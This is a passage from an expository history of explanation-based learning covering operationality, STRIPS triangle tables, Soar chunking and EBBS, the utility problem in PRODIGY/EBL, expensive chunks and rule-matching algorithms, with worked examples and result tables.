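Another answer was to keep the terms and record when the program can use them. *Reasoning About Operationality for Explanation-Based Learning* describes ROE, a program that proves that the terms in a learned rule are operational for the training example. ROE then generalizes that proof, just as EBG generalizes the proof about the target concept, and attaches the resulting conditions to the rule. A stacking rule might then require the upper object to have a shape whose volume the program can calculate.

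Any criterion must also settle how far down the proof a program should go. In the stacking proof, a rule that stops at "*x* is lighter than *y*" covers many pairs of objects but leaves the program to work out the weights, while a rule that goes down to volume, density and end tables is easy to check but covers far fewer pairs. Segre (1987), in *On the Operationality/Generality Trade-Off in Explanation-Based Learning*, measured both sides of this trade-off in ARMS, a system that learns robot assembly. Braverman and Russell (1988), in *Boundaries of Operationality*, call the best stopping point the boundary of operationality and consider finding it the central task of every EBL system.

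### Several meanings in one word

Part of the disagreement came from the word "operational" itself. Dietterich and Bennett, in *Varieties of Operationality*, trace it to Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a scientific term has a clear meaning only if there is a procedure for identifying its instances. In the work on Hearts, "operational" meant that a player could carry out the advice, could do so efficiently, and would approximately achieve the original aim. Bridgman's definition included only the first of these conditions. The 1986 account of EBG dealt almost entirely with efficiency.

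Dietterich and Bennett replace the word with more exact ones. They call a goal *G* achievable for an agent *Ag*, in an environment *E* and with limited resources *R*, if there is a series of actions *A* that meets two conditions:

```
achievable(G, Ag, E, R)   if   acts(Ag, G, E, R, A)
                          and  achieves(Ag, G, E, R, A)
```

The first condition is that the agent will perform *A* when given the goal, and the second is that *A* achieves the goal. In Hearts, the environment includes the rule that players can't see each other's cards, and the resources might include 30 seconds to choose a card. "Avoid taking points" fails the first condition whenever the player has no way to select the right card, even if the player holds it.

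The definition helps with an apparent paradox. If a program can turn a goal into actions and then carry them out, the goal seems to have been achievable all along. Dietterich and Bennett reply that one agent rewrites the goal and a different agent acts on it. LEX, the integration program from Rutgers, can use exhaustive search to find out whether a step helps to solve an integral. The component that picks the next step has no time to search and can only consult stored rules. Once LEX gives it a rule, that component can determine whether a step helps, which it could not do before.

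Approximation needs a different measure, because "achieved" and "not achieved" can't describe a strategy that usually works. Dietterich and Bennett use a utility function, which assigns a value to an agent's actions. The function can reward accuracy, speed or both. "Play a low card" does not guarantee a trick without points, but it tends to keep the player's score down, so it can have high utility. If some problems occur more often than others, the agent should maximize its expected utility, which may mean doing badly on rare problems to do very well on common ones.

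### Keller's LEXCOP and METALEX

Richard Keller, one of Mitchell's co-authors on the EBG paper, had been moving towards such a measure for several years. His LEXCOP, a design that was apparently never implemented, applied Mostow's approach to concepts instead of advice. Its target concept was a useful step in integration, defined as one on the path that reaches a solution with the least effort. Testing a step directly against that definition may take a huge search. LEXCOP would have rewritten the definition, without using examples, as a pattern that a program could match against the integral being solved. Like FOO, it treated each term as either operational or not.

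METALEX, which Keller proposed in 1984, treated operationality as a matter of degree. According to Ellman, the program would measure how much computing time it spent on each part of a concept's definition. The slowest part was the least operational, so the program would work on that part next. It would also count how often a simplified definition let in the wrong cases or left out the right ones. If one condition took up most of the time and was nearly always true, METALEX could drop it, provided tests showed that the resulting mistakes were rare.

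The program would also have a description of its task and of how its own problem solver worked, which it could use to select what to learn. When one part of the problem solver became faster, another part would often become the bottleneck, and METALEX could then select a new concept to learn.

Keller's 1987 dissertation put into practice the idea of giving up the ability to solve some problems in order to solve others better. According to Dietterich and Bennett, his program MetaLEX changed its problem solver so that it solved most problems correctly and very efficiently but could no longer solve some of them at all. Its overall performance improved by the measures Keller chose. A user who needed one of the abandoned problems solved would presumably have chosen a different measure, and the method provides no way to decide which measure is right.

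By 1988 the concept of operationality had become very broad. At a symposium on EBL that year, Sridhar Mahadevan asked the audience to name a factor that could *not* influence operationality, and nobody did. Dietterich and Bennett concluded that researchers should stop talking about operationalizing a goal and instead talk about improving a problem solver, and that they should state what they count as an improvement.

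### Playing Hearts with the advice

FOO produced advice that a player could follow, but a player also has to choose between pieces of advice that apply at the same time and recommend different cards. More than fifteen years after Mostow's thesis, Fürnkranz and colleagues knew of no program that had used this advice to play Hearts. They built one that learned how much weight to give each piece of advice.

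The researchers took 11 pieces of operational advice from the thesis and divided them into two groups. Some recommend cards, such as "play a card that takes the trick" or "get rid of all your cards in one suit". Others describe the state of the game, for example whether the queen of spades is out or whether an opponent is void in a suit. After splitting some of the advice by suit and by opponent, they had 9 recommendations and 17 descriptions.

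The descriptions determine how much weight each recommendation gets. To choose a card, the program adds up the weights of all the recommendations in favor of it, and plays the card with the highest total. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score instead of from correct answers. After each trick, the program updates the weight *w* of every recommendation that favored the card it played:

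```
new w = old w + α × (w in the next situation − old w)
```

The number *α* sets the size of the adjustment. After the last trick, the program replaces the next weight with the result of the game, scaled from 0 for the worst possible score to 1 for the best. Information about the result gradually reaches earlier tricks.

One version stored its weights in a table. To keep the table small, the researchers left out the counts of cards played and merged the two tests for a void. That left nine yes-or-no descriptions, which give 512 possible situations. With nine recommendations in each situation, the table had 4,608 weights. Another version used a small neural network, which could take all 17 descriptions as inputs.

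The researchers trained three copies of the network by having them play against each other. Each copy then played 100,000 three-player games against two fixed opponents. The "voting" player used the same recommendations but always gave them equal weight, and the "random" player chose a legal card at random. The table shows the average points per game, where fewer is better.

| Player | Games with copy 1 | Games with copy 2 | Games with copy 3 |
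|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 3.86 | 3.45 | 3.59 |
| Voting player | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.26 |
| Random player | 6.90 | 7.22 | 6.97 |

All three learners won, but most of the advantage over random play came from the advice itself. On average, the voting player took about 2.8 fewer points than the random player, and the learner took about 0.6 fewer than the voting player.

Learning the weights took experience. In a separate experiment, the table version was still worse than the voting player after 1,000 training games and reached its best performance after about 10,000. Different versions and training methods leveled off at almost the same standard, which Fürnkranz and colleagues take as a sign that the advice limits how much the program can improve. Their variant of Hearts rewards a player for capturing the jack of diamonds or for "shooting the moon" (taking all the penalty cards), but none of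 the 11 pieces of advice covers either. The program could learn when to follow the advice it had, but it could not add the missing advice.

The researchers did not set out to build a strong Hearts player, and they did not test the program against people or the best existing programs. They found that adding up the recommendations worked better than following the one with the highest weight, even though each weight was supposed to predict the result of following that recommendation. They suspected that the predictions were too uncertain for the program to rely on any one of them, and they left open the question of how to train several advisers together.

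## Storing solved problems as new rules

FOO's derivations could be long, and a planning program may have to search through many possibilities before finding a way to move one box. A program that keeps the result in a general form can skip most of this work next time. STRIPS, the robot planner of 1972, stored whole plans. Soar, a problem-solving system from the 1980s that is still in use, stores the result of each subproblem as a new rule, which its designers call a chunk.

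### Robot plans in STRIPS

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain their method with the task of fetching a box. The robot is in Room 1, the box is in Room 2, and Door 1 connects the two rooms. STRIPS describes each action by what it requires, what it makes false and what it makes true:

```
go-through(d, r, s)        requires  robot in r; d connects r and s
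                           deletes   robot in r
                           adds      robot in s

push-through(b, d, r, s)   requires  robot in r; b in r; d connects r and s
                           deletes   robot in r; b in r
                           adds      robot in s; b in s
```

STRIPS works backwards from the task. Pushing the box through the door would bring it into Room 1, but the robot must be in Room 2 to do that, so it first has to go through the door. The finished plan is go-through(Door 1, Room 1, Room 2) followed by push-through(Box 1, Door 1, Room 2, Room 1).

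STRIPS stores the plan in a triangle table, which records where each step gets the facts it requires. In slightly simplified form, the table for this plan is:

| | True from the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required for step 1 (go through) | Robot in Room 1; Door 1 connects the rooms | | |
| Required for step 2 (push through) | Box in Room 2; Door 1 connects the rooms | Robot in Room 2 | |
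| True at the end | | | Robot in Room 1; box in Room 1 |

The left column contains the conditions for the whole plan. The table also gives the conditions for starting partway through. If the robot is already in Room 2 with the box, it can begin with step 2, however it got there. In a longer plan, the robot can start at any step if the conditions that the remaining steps require, but do not produce themselves, already hold.

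To generalize the plan, STRIPS first makes the table far too general. It replaces each occurrence of a constant in the left column with a new variable, so the two mentions of Door 1 become unrelated. It then repeats its original proofs that each step's requirements hold, and each match in a proof forces certain variables to be the same. For instance, the room the robot enters must be the room that contains the box. The starting and final rooms can still differ, and the object need not be a box.

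The general table needed one further correction. Suppose a plan pushes one box to the window and another to the door. The original table correctly shows the first box still at the window after the second push. In the general table, variables replace the two boxes, and if both variables later stand for the same box, the table would put that box in two places at once. STRIPS therefore keeps the first box's location only if the two boxes are different.

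### Using part of a stored plan

A stored plan can serve as a macro-operator, a series of actions that a planner treats as a single step in a larger plan. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that has learned to close a window and turn off a light by pushing a box to the window, climbing on it, closing the window and going to the light switch. If asked to close another window and lock a door, the robot can reuse the steps for closing a window and leave out the rest. The real robot could do neither task. A plan with *n* steps contains 2ⁿ − 1 possible selections of steps, or 15 for a plan with four, and the triangle table lets the planner use most of the workable ones without storing each separately.

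Ellman notes that STRIPS could have compressed each plan into one new action but kept the table instead. The table records how the steps depend on one another, so a planner can determine which parts it can use alone and which steps it can reorder.

The table also helps when something goes wrong. A program called PLANEX supervises the robot, and after each action it looks for the latest step in the plan from which the robot could start. If another box is already under the window, PLANEX skips the pushing. If a push fails, PLANEX repeats it. Because the plan contains variables, PLANEX can sometimes substitute other objects. If the door to the third room is locked, for example, the robot may be able to get there through a fourth room by reusing the first part of the plan with different doors. PLANEX calls for a new plan only when the robot can't start from any step.

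### What Soar does at an impasse

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell built Soar as a general problem solver and added learning afterwards. Its working memory holds the current situation, the task and any intermediate results, and its long-term memory consists of if-then rules. All rules that match the situation fire at once. They propose operators, which are possible steps, and create preferences among them, such as "this one is better than that one" or "reject this one". A fixed procedure then combines the preferences and selects an operator.

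Soar reaches an impasse when it lacks the knowledge to proceed. The preferences may leave two operators tied or rank each above the other, or no rule may be able to carry out the operator Soar has selected. Soar then sets up a subproblem of finding the missing knowledge and works on it with the same rules and procedures as any other problem. If it reaches another impasse there, it sets up a subproblem within the subproblem.

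Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, illustrate this with the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame with one empty cell:

```
Start
2 3 1
_ 8 4
7 6 5

Desired
1 2 3
8 _ 4
7 6 5
```

The researchers gave Soar a strategy for the puzzle. It should first get the empty cell into position, then the 1, then the 2, and so on. Each stage may disturb what earlier stages achieved, provided that everything is back in place when the stage ends. The first stage goes as follows:

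1. Soar selects the operator "place the empty cell". No rule can carry it out, so Soar sets up a subproblem to find moves that will.
2. Three tiles could slide into the empty cell: the 8, the 7 and the 2. No rule prefers any of them, so Soar sets up a second subproblem to choose.
3. Soar decides to evaluate moving the 8. No rule can rate the move, so Soar sets up a third subproblem and tries the move on an imaginary board.
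4. The empty cell lands in the center, where it belongs. Soar rates the move a success, which breaks the tie. It then makes the move on the actual board, which completes the first stage.

### Building the chunk

Soar learns a new rule whenever a subproblem produces a result. In the third subproblem, the result was the rating "success". Soar builds the new rule's conditions from the items that its rules used during the subproblem and that were already in working memory before the subproblem began. These include the move under evaluation, the positions of the 8 and the empty cell, and the desired position of the empty cell. The imaginary board does not become a condition because Soar created it during the subproblem.

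Soar then replaces the labels of particular objects with variables. Apart from some bookkeeping, the chunk amounts to this:

```
if    the move under evaluation takes a tile from cell c to cell d
and   c and d are adjacent, and d is empty
and   the desired position of the empty cell is c
then  the move is a success
```

The next time Soar considers such a move, this rule fires and the third impasse does not occur. Soar also forms chunks from the outer subproblems. According to Ellman, Soar had to resolve three impasses to place the empty cell the first time, but none when it met the same problem or a similar one again.

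The chunks for placing the 1 apply whenever the empty cell is in the center and the 1 is in the upper right or lower left corner, wherever the other seven tiles are. That covers 5,040 solvable boards. The same chunks work for both corners because Soar's description of the puzzle records which cells are adjacent but not in which direction, so a path along the top edge has the same description as its mirror image along the left edge.

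Each chunk helps with one decision, and Soar goes through its usual decision procedure between moves, so the moves are not stored as one fixed sequence. The method also isn't specific to puzzles. *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1984) reports tests on the eight-puzzle, tic-tac-toe and part of R1, an expert system for configuring computers. Soar improved with practice and transferred what it learned to new situations. However, much of the evidence came from counting decisions, and Ellman points out that each decision may take longer when there are more rules to check.

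### The power law of practice

Chunking began as an idea about human memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people remember things in chunks, familiar patterns that each count as one item. This could explain why people can hold about the same number of items in short-term memory whether the items are simple or complex, and why chess masters reproduce a position from memory better than novices.

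In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom used chunks to explain how people speed up with practice. In many tasks, performance time seemed to follow a power law:

```
T = a × N^(−b)
```

Here *T* is the time taken on attempt *N*, *a* is the time taken on the first attempt, and *b* determines how quickly the person improves. If *a* is 60 seconds and *b* is 0.5, the 4th attempt takes 30 seconds, the 16th takes 15 and the 64th takes 7.5. The person in this example keeps improving, but has to quadruple the total number of attempts to halve the time again.

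Newell and Rosenbloom's explanation was that people learn small patterns first and combine them into larger ones. Small patterns recur often, so they soon start to save time. Larger patterns save more time on each use but recur less often, so progress slows. Rosenbloom's programs imitated this by learning only from subproblems that contained no further subproblems. Once chunks had replaced the lowest level, the programs could learn from the level above.

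In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reanalyzed data from 24 experiments and found that an exponential curve fitted individual learners better than the power law did. On an exponential curve, each attempt cuts the time by the same proportion. Someone who went from 60 seconds on the 1st attempt to 30 on the 4th would reach 15 on the 7th, instead of on the 16th as under the power law.

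Much of the earlier evidence came from averages over many people. Averaging can make exponential curves look like a power law, because fast learners produce a steep drop at the start and slow learners keep the average falling long afterwards. If this is right, a model that gives each learner a power law reproduces a pattern found mainly in group averages.

Soar also learns more abruptly than people do. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that Soar can use a rule after learning it once, whereas ACT-R, another model of human cognition, must learn a rule several times first. To closely model how people learn procedures, researchers had to make Soar work more like ACT-R.

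### How chunking differs from EBG

Chunking and EBG have corresponding parts:

| EBG | Chunking in Soar |
|---|---|
| Target concept | Situations in which the subproblem would give this result |
| Training example | The situation in which the impasse arose |
| Domain theory | The rules Soar already has |
| Proof | The rule firings that led to the result |
| Operationality criterion | A condition may mention only things that existed before the subproblem |

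A person has to supply EBG with a target concept and an operationality criterion, but Soar gets both from the impasse. The impasse determines what Soar needs to learn, and the boundary of the subproblem determines how far back Soar traces the reasoning. Soar can check conditions outside that boundary without setting up the subproblem again.

EBG generalizes by working back through the general rules behind a proof, but the early chunking algorithm in Soar had only a record of the particular facts that its rules had matched. It replaced every occurrence of an object's label with the same variable, required different variables to stand for different objects, and left numbers and other values unchanged.

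Many chunks were too specific. In the stacking problem that Mitchell and colleagues used, early chunking would have kept the box's exact volume and density. Early versions also kept every fact that a rule had consulted, even if the rule led to a dead end. A later version left out the facts used only in dead ends by tracing back from the result, but it still kept exact values.

Soar's learning method could produce rules that were too broad, although its designers had accepted narrow rules because they believed this could never happen. The problem arises because some reasoning depends on things that a trace of facts does not contain. Suppose a robot checks a route during a subproblem, notes each obstacle it finds, and concludes that the route is clear because it has made no notes. The trace contains no fact that explains the missing notes, so the chunk may leave out the condition that there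 are no obstacles. The robot could then use the chunk on a blocked route and conclude that the route is clear.

Chunks can also be wrong when they omit preferences, which rank operators. Soar's designers assumed that preferences only help it find an answer faster, so they left them out of chunks. But if a rule ranks an operator as a last resort, the operator's result may be correct only because everything else has failed. A chunk that omits the ranking could recommend that operator before the others have been tried.

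### Explanation-based behavior summarization

In 1987 Ellman asked why Soar did not retrieve the definitions of the rules it had used and analyze them as EGGS does, and suggested that Soar's rule language might make this too hard. Soar now does something similar. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) reports that a complete reimplementation of chunking uses explanation-based behavior summarization (EBBS), which Mazin Assanie described in a 2022 dissertation.

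EBBS records the variables in each rule that fires, the facts they matched, and any restrictions on their values, such as "less than 7". When one rule's conclusion supplies another rule's condition, EBBS identifies which of their variables must refer to the same thing. If a variable in one rule corresponds to a constant in the other, EBBS sets the variable to that constant. The other variables can take any value the recorded restrictions allow.

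*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, shows the difference with a program that does subtraction. One of the older chunks applies to problems like 500 − 7, in which the program must borrow from the 5 because the middle digit is 0. The chunk includes the digits 5, 0, 0 and 7 as conditions and always gives 3 as the last digit of the answer, so it doesn't apply to 302 − 8.

The EBBS chunk applies whenever the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, the next digit is 0, and the digit after that is at least 1. There are 45 ways for the upper digit to be smaller than the lower one and nine possible digits to borrow from, so the older algorithm would have needed 405 rules to cover the same cases. In total, the program learned 1,263 rules with the older algorithm and 8 with EBBS.

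EBBS still could not learn the stacking rule in its full form. The conditions of Soar's rules can compare two numbers but can't multiply them. If a subproblem multiplies volume by density and then checks that the product is less than 5, EBBS has to fix the volume and density at their original values to be sure the check still holds. The subtraction program avoids this restriction by looking up answers in a stored table of arithmetic facts.

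Laird writes that the new design makes chunks correct, relative to the reasoning they summarize, and as general as possible without being too general, but the Soar manual lists several ways chunks can still go wrong. The problem with missing facts, as in the obstacle example, remains. Users can tell Soar to reject any chunk that depends on a missing fact, but this setting is off by default because it would stop some programs from learning anything. Soar can now also include relevant preferences in a chunk's conditions, but users have to turn that on too.

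Soar does not form a chunk if the reasoning involved a random choice or a choice based on numerical estimates of reward, because the same subproblem might have a different result another time. Laird's group plans to allow such chunks once enough experience supports them.

Chunking is off by default in Soar, so developers decide whether a program should learn and in which subproblems. They have used Soar for robots, computer games and large simulations. When a program plans ahead to choose between operators, chunking turns the planning into rules that make the choice directly. If the plan yields a numerical rating, the chunk can serve as a first estimate for reinforcement learning to adjust. Chunking can also replace step-by-step execution of a complex operator. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, a robot that people teach through conversation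 uses chunking to learn how to carry out new verbs.

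## When learned rules slow the learner down

A search control rule specifies which steps a problem solver should try or avoid, but the solver still uses its usual procedure to solve the problem. Like a chunk, the rule saves time only when it applies, but the program has to check it far more often than that. If the checks take longer than the search they prevent, the program gets slower as it learns, which researchers call the utility problem.

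### Learning when to move a constant

LEX2, the integration program from Rutgers, learned search control rules. Mitchell and colleagues use EBG to show how a program can learn such a rule from one integral, which takes two steps to solve:

```
∫ 7x² dx   →   7 ∫ x² dx      move the constant outside
           →   7x³/3 + c      apply the power rule
```

The target concept is the class of integrals for which moving a constant outside the integral sign is useful. The step is useful if the expression is not yet solved and the step makes it solvable. An expression is solved if it contains no integral sign. It is solvable if some step turns it into an expression that is solved or solvable.

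The program can easily prove that ∫7x² dx is not yet solved. To prove that the step makes it solvable, the program points to the end of the solution, where the power rule has removed the integral sign. But a rule for choosing the first step can refer only to the integral at the start. The program therefore works backwards through the two steps to find what the original expression must look like:

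| Point in the solution | Required form |
|---|---|
| After the power rule | Any function with no integral sign |
| Before the power rule | Any function times ∫ xʳ dx, where r is not −1 |
| Before moving the constant | Any function times ∫ k·xʳ dx, where r is not −1 |

The last row is the condition of the learned rule. If an expression has that form, the program should move the constant *k* outside the integral. The function in front can be 1, and the power can't be −1 because the power rule would then divide by zero.

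From one example, the program has learned to move the constant outside the integral in ∫5x⁹ dx but not in ∫7 sin x dx, where the step is just as useful, because the proof relied on the power rule. A rule with the condition "if the result is solvable" would cover both integrals, but to check it the program would have to solve the integral first. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a rule would slow the problem solver down. Their operationality criterion excludes it by allowing only features that are easy to compute.

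Steven Minton argued that this precaution was not enough. Even if each condition in a rule is easy to check, the rule may have so many conditions, or apply so rarely, that checking it wastes time.

### Learning from failure in PRODIGY

Minton built PRODIGY/EBL, the learning component of the problem solver PRODIGY, for a 1988 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon. Zito-Wolf (1991), in a *Book Review* of the published version, describes how it works. PRODIGY repeatedly decides which partial plan to extend, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to use it on. A goal here is a condition that the plan must bring about. PRODIGY/EBL learned rules for all four decisions, and it learned them from four kinds of event:

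- If a choice succeeded, it learned to prefer that choice in similar situations.
- If a choice failed, it learned to reject it.
- If a choice undid something the plan had already achieved, it learned to prefer an alternative. It did not reject the choice outright, because some plans can't avoid such interference.
- If every choice but one failed, it learned to select the remaining one.

Suppose a planner has to build a tower with block A on B and B on C. If it starts by putting A on B, it must take A off again before it can lift B. The planner can learn to place the lower block first by explaining why it wasted that move. The explanation depends on how planning works as well as on how blocks behave, so Minton gave PRODIGY/EBL a theory of the problem solver alongside the theory of each domain.

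Search control rules reduce search by leaving fewer options to consider at each step, while the stored plans of STRIPS reduce it by covering several steps at once. Zito-Wolf regards the two as complementary, and notes that PRODIGY's design put stored plans at a disadvantage because PRODIGY had to express them as a series of separate preferences.

### Calculating what a rule is worth

In 1987, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, wrote that the total benefit of applying control knowledge must outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth give Minton's formula:

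```
utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking
```

The average saving is the time a rule saves when the program uses it. The frequency of use is the proportion of checks in which the rule turns out to apply. The following figures are invented to show how the formula works:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving | 500 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Frequency of use | 1 check in 20 | 1 check in 200 |
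| Average cost of checking | 5 ms | 15 ms |
| Utility per check | 25 − 5 = 20 ms | 10 − 15 = −5 ms |

Over 1,000 checks, Rule A saves 20 seconds and Rule B loses 5. The program should delete Rule B, even though it saves four times as much as Rule A each time it applies.

The time spent checking a rule depends partly on how often it nearly applies. If the first nine of a rule's ten conditions hold and the last fails, the program has done almost all the work of checking the rule but can't use it. A rule that fails on its first condition takes much less time to check.

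PRODIGY/EBL first simplified each new rule to make it faster to check, then monitored it in use. It directly measured the time spent checking the rule, but estimated the time the rule saved using only the example that had produced it. When the total checking time exceeded the total estimated time saved, it deleted the rule. According to Zito-Wolf, it typically kept only about 20 percent of the rules it generated.

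### How much faster PRODIGY became

Minton tested PRODIGY/EBL on stacking blocks, moving a robot and boxes between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. The system learned from one set of problems, evaluated its rules during a settling period, and was then tested on new problems of increasing difficulty. Zito-Wolf reports that learning made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from handwritten rules. PRODIGY/EBL also beat stored plans in two of the three domains. Minton measured the effects of simplifying the rules and deleting the poor ones separately, and found both critical to the system's performance.

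Oren Etzioni later ran the same problem sets and found larger gains. Etzioni and Etzioni (1994), in *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments*, give the total computing time for roughly 100 problems in each domain:

| Source of control rules | Blocks | Robot and rooms | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,182 s | 4,347 s | 4,391 s |
| PRODIGY/EBL | 139 s | 292 s | 1,262 s |
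| STATIC | 47 s | 226 s | 685 s |
| People | 46 s | 193 s | 948 s |

With the rules from PRODIGY/EBL, PRODIGY was about 16 times as fast at stacking blocks, 15 times as fast at the robot problems and 3.5 times as fast at scheduling. STATIC, Etzioni's program that learned without examples, did better still in every domain.

These ratios depend on a time limit, because PRODIGY stopped working on any problem after 150 seconds. Without control rules, it reached that limit on 12, 18 and 23 problems in the three domains. Nobody knows how long those problems would have taken, so the true gains could be larger.

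A time limit can reverse the result of an experiment. Etzioni and Etzioni repeat an imaginary case from a 1991 paper by Segre and others, in which a program attempts five problems before and after learning. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, learning appears to raise the total time from 2,500 to 2,975 seconds. With a limit of 3,000 seconds, it reduces the total from 4,500 to 3,613, because the program has time to finish a hard problem that the shorter limit cut off. Etzioni and Etzioni devised tests that treat unfinished problems as unfavorably as possible for the system that appears faster. Most of the speedups in Etzioni's data remained statistically significant in these tests.

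Zito-Wolf had other reservations. If control rules remove options at every step, their advantage should grow exponentially with the length of the problem, but Minton's results did not clearly show this. Minton had also ordered the training problems from easy to hard, because the system learned better rules from simple problems. In ordinary use, problems may not come in that order.

### Expensive chunks

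Soar had no step for deleting rules, so it shows what happens when a program keeps everything it learns. Laird and colleagues had counted decisions to measure the benefit of chunking. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom's *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990) also measured time. In all eight tasks tested, chunking cut the number of actions Soar had to perform to a fifth or less. In four of them, however, Soar spent more time matching rules than it had before chunking. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, it performed about one-seventh as many actions, but each took 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall.

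The number of rules was not to blame, since Soar had learned only five chunks for the magic square. The trouble was that a single chunk could take a huge amount of work to match. Tambe and colleagues explain this with a robot that has to travel four steps across a large grid. Each point is connected to four others, and after one successful trip Soar learns a rule like this:

```
if    the robot is at x and wants to reach d
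and   x is connected to y, y to z, z to w, and w to d
then  prefer moving from x to y
```

Soar's matcher finds every way of satisfying a rule's conditions and can't use knowledge of the task to guide its search. For this chunk, it finds four possibilities for *y*, 16 for *y* and *z*, 64 after the third connection and 256 after the fourth, which makes 340 partial matches in all. When Soar solved the problem without the chunk, it considered only four moves at each of the four steps, and it could use knowledge of the task to guide that search.

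Such chunks were rare. The four slow tasks were the only ones Tambe and colleagues could find among several dozen in the project's history. But Soar's designers wanted a system that could run indefinitely without supervision, and one very slow chunk could almost halt it.

The Soar researchers did not adopt Minton's solution, because Soar can't examine its own rules and they did not want a fixed mechanism to select which ones to keep. They also rejected a time limit on matching, which might cut off a rule when Soar needed it to control an external device. Putting a rule's conditions in the best order removed half to three-quarters of the extra matching work, but finding that order could take an hour for a single rule.

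### Restricting what rules can express

Tambe and colleagues instead restricted how programmers can describe tasks to Soar. In the original description of the grid, the attribute "connected" has four values for each point. The restriction allows each attribute only one value, so a programmer has to replace "connected" with "up", "down", "left" and "right". Each condition of a chunk can then match in only one way, and the time spent matching grows in proportion to the number of conditions.

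The price is that the chunks are less general. The original chunk covers any two points joined by a path of four steps. The restricted chunk covers only points joined by the same sequence of directions, such as up, right, up, right. For a path of length *p*, Soar needs (*p* + 1)² restricted chunks to cover the same pairs of points as one original chunk. The formulas that Tambe and colleagues derive give these costs:

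| Path length | Partial matches for one general chunk | Restricted chunks needed | Partial matches for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,398,100 | 121 | 1,210 |

Even a large collection of narrow rules is therefore cheaper to match than one broad rule, because the broad rule makes Soar find every path when it needs only one. Measured run times showed the same pattern:

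| Task | Time after learning, unrestricted | Chunks | Time after learning, restricted | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 34.6 s | 11 | 8.9 s | 86 |
| Grid | 12.7 s | 17 | 3.1 s | 142 |
| Magic square | 18.7 s | 5 | 2.7 s | 5 |

These figures leave out some drawbacks of restricting the chunks. The researchers chose extra training problems by hand until the restricted chunks covered the same cases as the unrestricted ones. A robot that met its problems by chance would probably take longer to reach the same coverage. Programmers also have to describe tasks less naturally. For example, they can't simply state that a table has three blocks on it, but must link the blocks in a list, each pointing to the next.

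### Matching 100,000 rules

Even rules that are each quick to match can slow a system down if there are enough of them. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), Robert Doorenbos examined several systems that learned very large numbers of rules, including one that learned 113,938, more than any AI system before it. The standard matching algorithms, Rete and Treat, slowed down as the rules accumulated, partly because each new fact affected more and more of them.

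Rete saves time by storing partial matches. When a new fact arrives, Rete tries to combine it with the partial matches for the conditions that come earlier in each rule, even when there are none and the attempt must fail. Doorenbos's remedy, right unlinking, disconnects that part of the rule until a partial match appears. This removed almost all the slowdown in one system with 100,000 rules, but another system still slowed drastically as it learned 35,000.

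*Combining Left and Right Unlinking* adds the opposite shortcut, which stops Rete from passing on partial matches when no fact satisfies the next condition. The two shortcuts can interfere with each other, so the paper also gives a way to combine them that provably minimizes the interference. With both, Rete handled large numbers of rules in a wider range of systems.

Unlinking avoids work that can't produce a match, but some rules match in too many ways. *CORGI* (2025), a paper on a newer matching algorithm, gives the example of a rule that applies to any five objects out of 100. The rule has 10 billion matches, and Rete would need at least 400 gigabytes of memory to store them.

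### When explanations repeat themselves

Deleting bad rules and matching rules faster both deal with rules a program has already learned. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) tried to predict which explanations would produce good rules, and argued that PRODIGY/EBL succeeds when it can find nonrecursive explanations.

An explanation is recursive if it proves a condition using another instance of the same condition. To clear a block, for example, a robot may first have to clear the block on top of it, and then the one on top of that. An explanation based on a tower of three blocks produces a rule for towers of three, and a tower of four needs another rule with more conditions. A nonrecursive explanation, such as that the robot can't pick up a block while holding another, needs the same few conditions whatever the height of the tower.

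The distinction helps explain why most of the useful rules in Minton's experiments came from failures and interactions between goals. Zito-Wolf notes that explanations of success tend to be recursive, because they must account for every step to the end of the plan, whereas a failure may have a single cause. LEX2's definition of "solvable" is also recursive, so its rule covered only integrals that the same two steps would solve.

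Etzioni's theory predicted that STATIC could match PRODIGY/EBL by looking for nonrecursive explanations in a domain's definition, and experiments confirmed this in all three of Minton's domains. But the theory was incomplete as a test for individual rules.

### Testing a rule before trusting it

*COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) identifies two weaknesses in how PRODIGY/EBL evaluated its rules. PRODIGY/EBL used a single example, which might not be typical, to estimate how much time each rule would save, and it ignored interactions between rules. If two rules prevent the same useless search, for instance, the second takes extra time to check but saves none. Gratch and DeJong report that PRODIGY/EBL could make a planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning.

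Their program COMPOSER puts each new rule on trial. While PRODIGY solves a problem, COMPOSER checks the candidate rules but does not act on them. Afterwards it works out how much of the search each rule would have prevented, and subtracts the time spent checking the rule. It repeats this on further problems until it can tell with reasonable confidence whether the average is above or below zero. If *m* is a rule's average net saving per problem and *s* is the standard deviation, COMPOSER needs roughly this many problems:

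```
n > a² × (s / m)²
```

The value of *a* depends on the confidence level and is about 1.64 for the 90 percent that Gratch and DeJong used. If a rule saves 2 seconds per problem on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, COMPOSER can accept it after about 11 problems. If it saves only half a second on average, with the same standard deviation, COMPOSER needs about 174 problems.

When several rules pass, COMPOSER adopts the one with the highest average saving. It then discards its statistics on the remaining candidates and starts again, because the new rule may have changed how much they would save.

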